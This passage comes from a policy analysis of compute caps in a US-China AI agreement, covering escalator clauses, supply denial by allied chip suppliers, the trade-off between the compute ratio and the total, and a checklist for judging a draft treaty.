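A widening gap between the compute China is allowed and the compute it has would show that the escalator was failing. The parties could check for this gap using American export licences and China's register. Repeated disputes over whether outsiders had reached the trigger would also show failure, and the parties could check those claims against shipments from packaging plants, sorted by destination.

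The text should also say what happens if the outside stock shrinks. Kokotajlo wants data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal collapses, so that a renewed race would not start with far more compute. A milder version would put China's extra chips in separate sites, which China would have to switch off if the aligned countries' stock fell back below 40 units.

#### Supply denial

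Here the clause might read: "Neither party shall permit sales of AI chips to the annex states beyond the number needed to replace worn-out chips." The aligned countries would then stay at 30 units, and the ratio and the total would stay the same.

This works only if the suppliers agree, and in this example the main suppliers are among the countries whose growth the clause would stop. South Korea would have to withhold memory from chips that its own companies wanted to buy. Friedman's objection is strongest here because the United States and China cannot carry out the clause alone.

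Supplier governments already work together in Pax Silica, but not to cap compute. Bits&Chips' *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains* links the initiative to an American strategy of "rebalancing" against China. Governments that joined to compete with China might not want to limit their own compute for the sake of an agreement with it.

Partial cooperation would still help. If the aligned countries doubled their compute only once, to 60 units, the ratio would be 2.7 and the total 220. The United States could also reserve 10 of its 100 units to rent to allied customers, which might make denial easier to accept and would change neither the total nor the ratio.

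Requests for exemptions would be an early sign of failure. A later sign would be a growing gap between the number of chips leaving packaging plants and the number listed in data-centre registers. Satellites could help find the missing chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that they reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Finding smaller sites would require sales records, building permits and informants.

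### Keeping the ratio or keeping the total

If the aligned countries add 90 units, the United States has to give up 90 to keep both the ratio and the total steady. The bloc ceiling takes this approach. The parties can instead use supply denial to prevent the growth.

If neither is possible, the parties must choose between holding the ratio at 2.2 and limiting the total. Holding the ratio means letting China add 0.46 units for every allied unit, so each allied unit raises the total by 1.46, and the 90 allied units would bring it to about 322. If China is not compensated, the total reaches only 280, but the ratio rises to 3.7.

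The right choice depends on what the cap is for. If the parties mainly fear that someone will build an AI that nobody can control, they should care more about the total, and about how much of it any one country can use. Under the escalator, the total rises to 328, which is 73 per cent more compute than they started with. If each mainly fears coercion by the other, the ratio matters more. If a treaty sets both the total and the ratio without ranking them, each party can cite whichever suits it.

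The people who worked on Plan A or commented on it disagree about how much compute to allow in total. Plan A lets compute grow quickly in audited data centres. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers "Plan A*", a variant that would let research continue but heavily restrict the supply of compute, and thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. The case for restricting supply is stronger under a bilateral cap, because nobody audits third states' data centres.

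China may not want to preserve the ratio anyway. Goldstein and Salib predict that Beijing would refuse permanent second place, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* relays the same prediction. Beijing might therefore prefer an escalator that slowly narrowed the gap.

Combining clauses looks more practical than relying on any one. Suppose the suppliers let the aligned countries double once, to 60 units, while the United States retires 15 and China adds 7. The ratio is still 2.2, and the total is 212, 12 per cent higher than at signing. The suppliers keep some of their sales, the allies get some growth and the United States gives up far less than under a strict bloc ceiling. If a supplier later sold more than agreed, an escalator with a firm upper limit would let China respond without leaving the treaty.

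The parties should expect to need that backup. According to Friedman, Plan A's own analysis gives its agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, even though the scenario assumes unusually wise American leadership.

### A checklist for judging a draft

1. Does the draft name the outside states that each clause covers, and say who can change the list?
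2. Does each limit or trigger clearly refer either to a stock or to growth in that stock, with a date and a unit?
3. What would the ratio and the total be if outsiders doubled their compute every year for two years? Repeat the calculation with the outsiders aligned with the United States, with China and with neither.
4. If the parties can't keep both the ratio and the total, which one gives way?
5. Is the error in the first count of outside compute much smaller than the distance to the trigger?
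6. Could a party that gained the right to add chips obtain them, and would it have to switch them off if the outside stock shrank?
7. Which suppliers have to act, what have they received for agreeing, and what happens if one refuses?
8. Do retired chips count until an inspector certifies their destruction?
9. Would the parties learn about an outsider's growth early enough to use the treaty's own remedies before one of them gave notice to leave?
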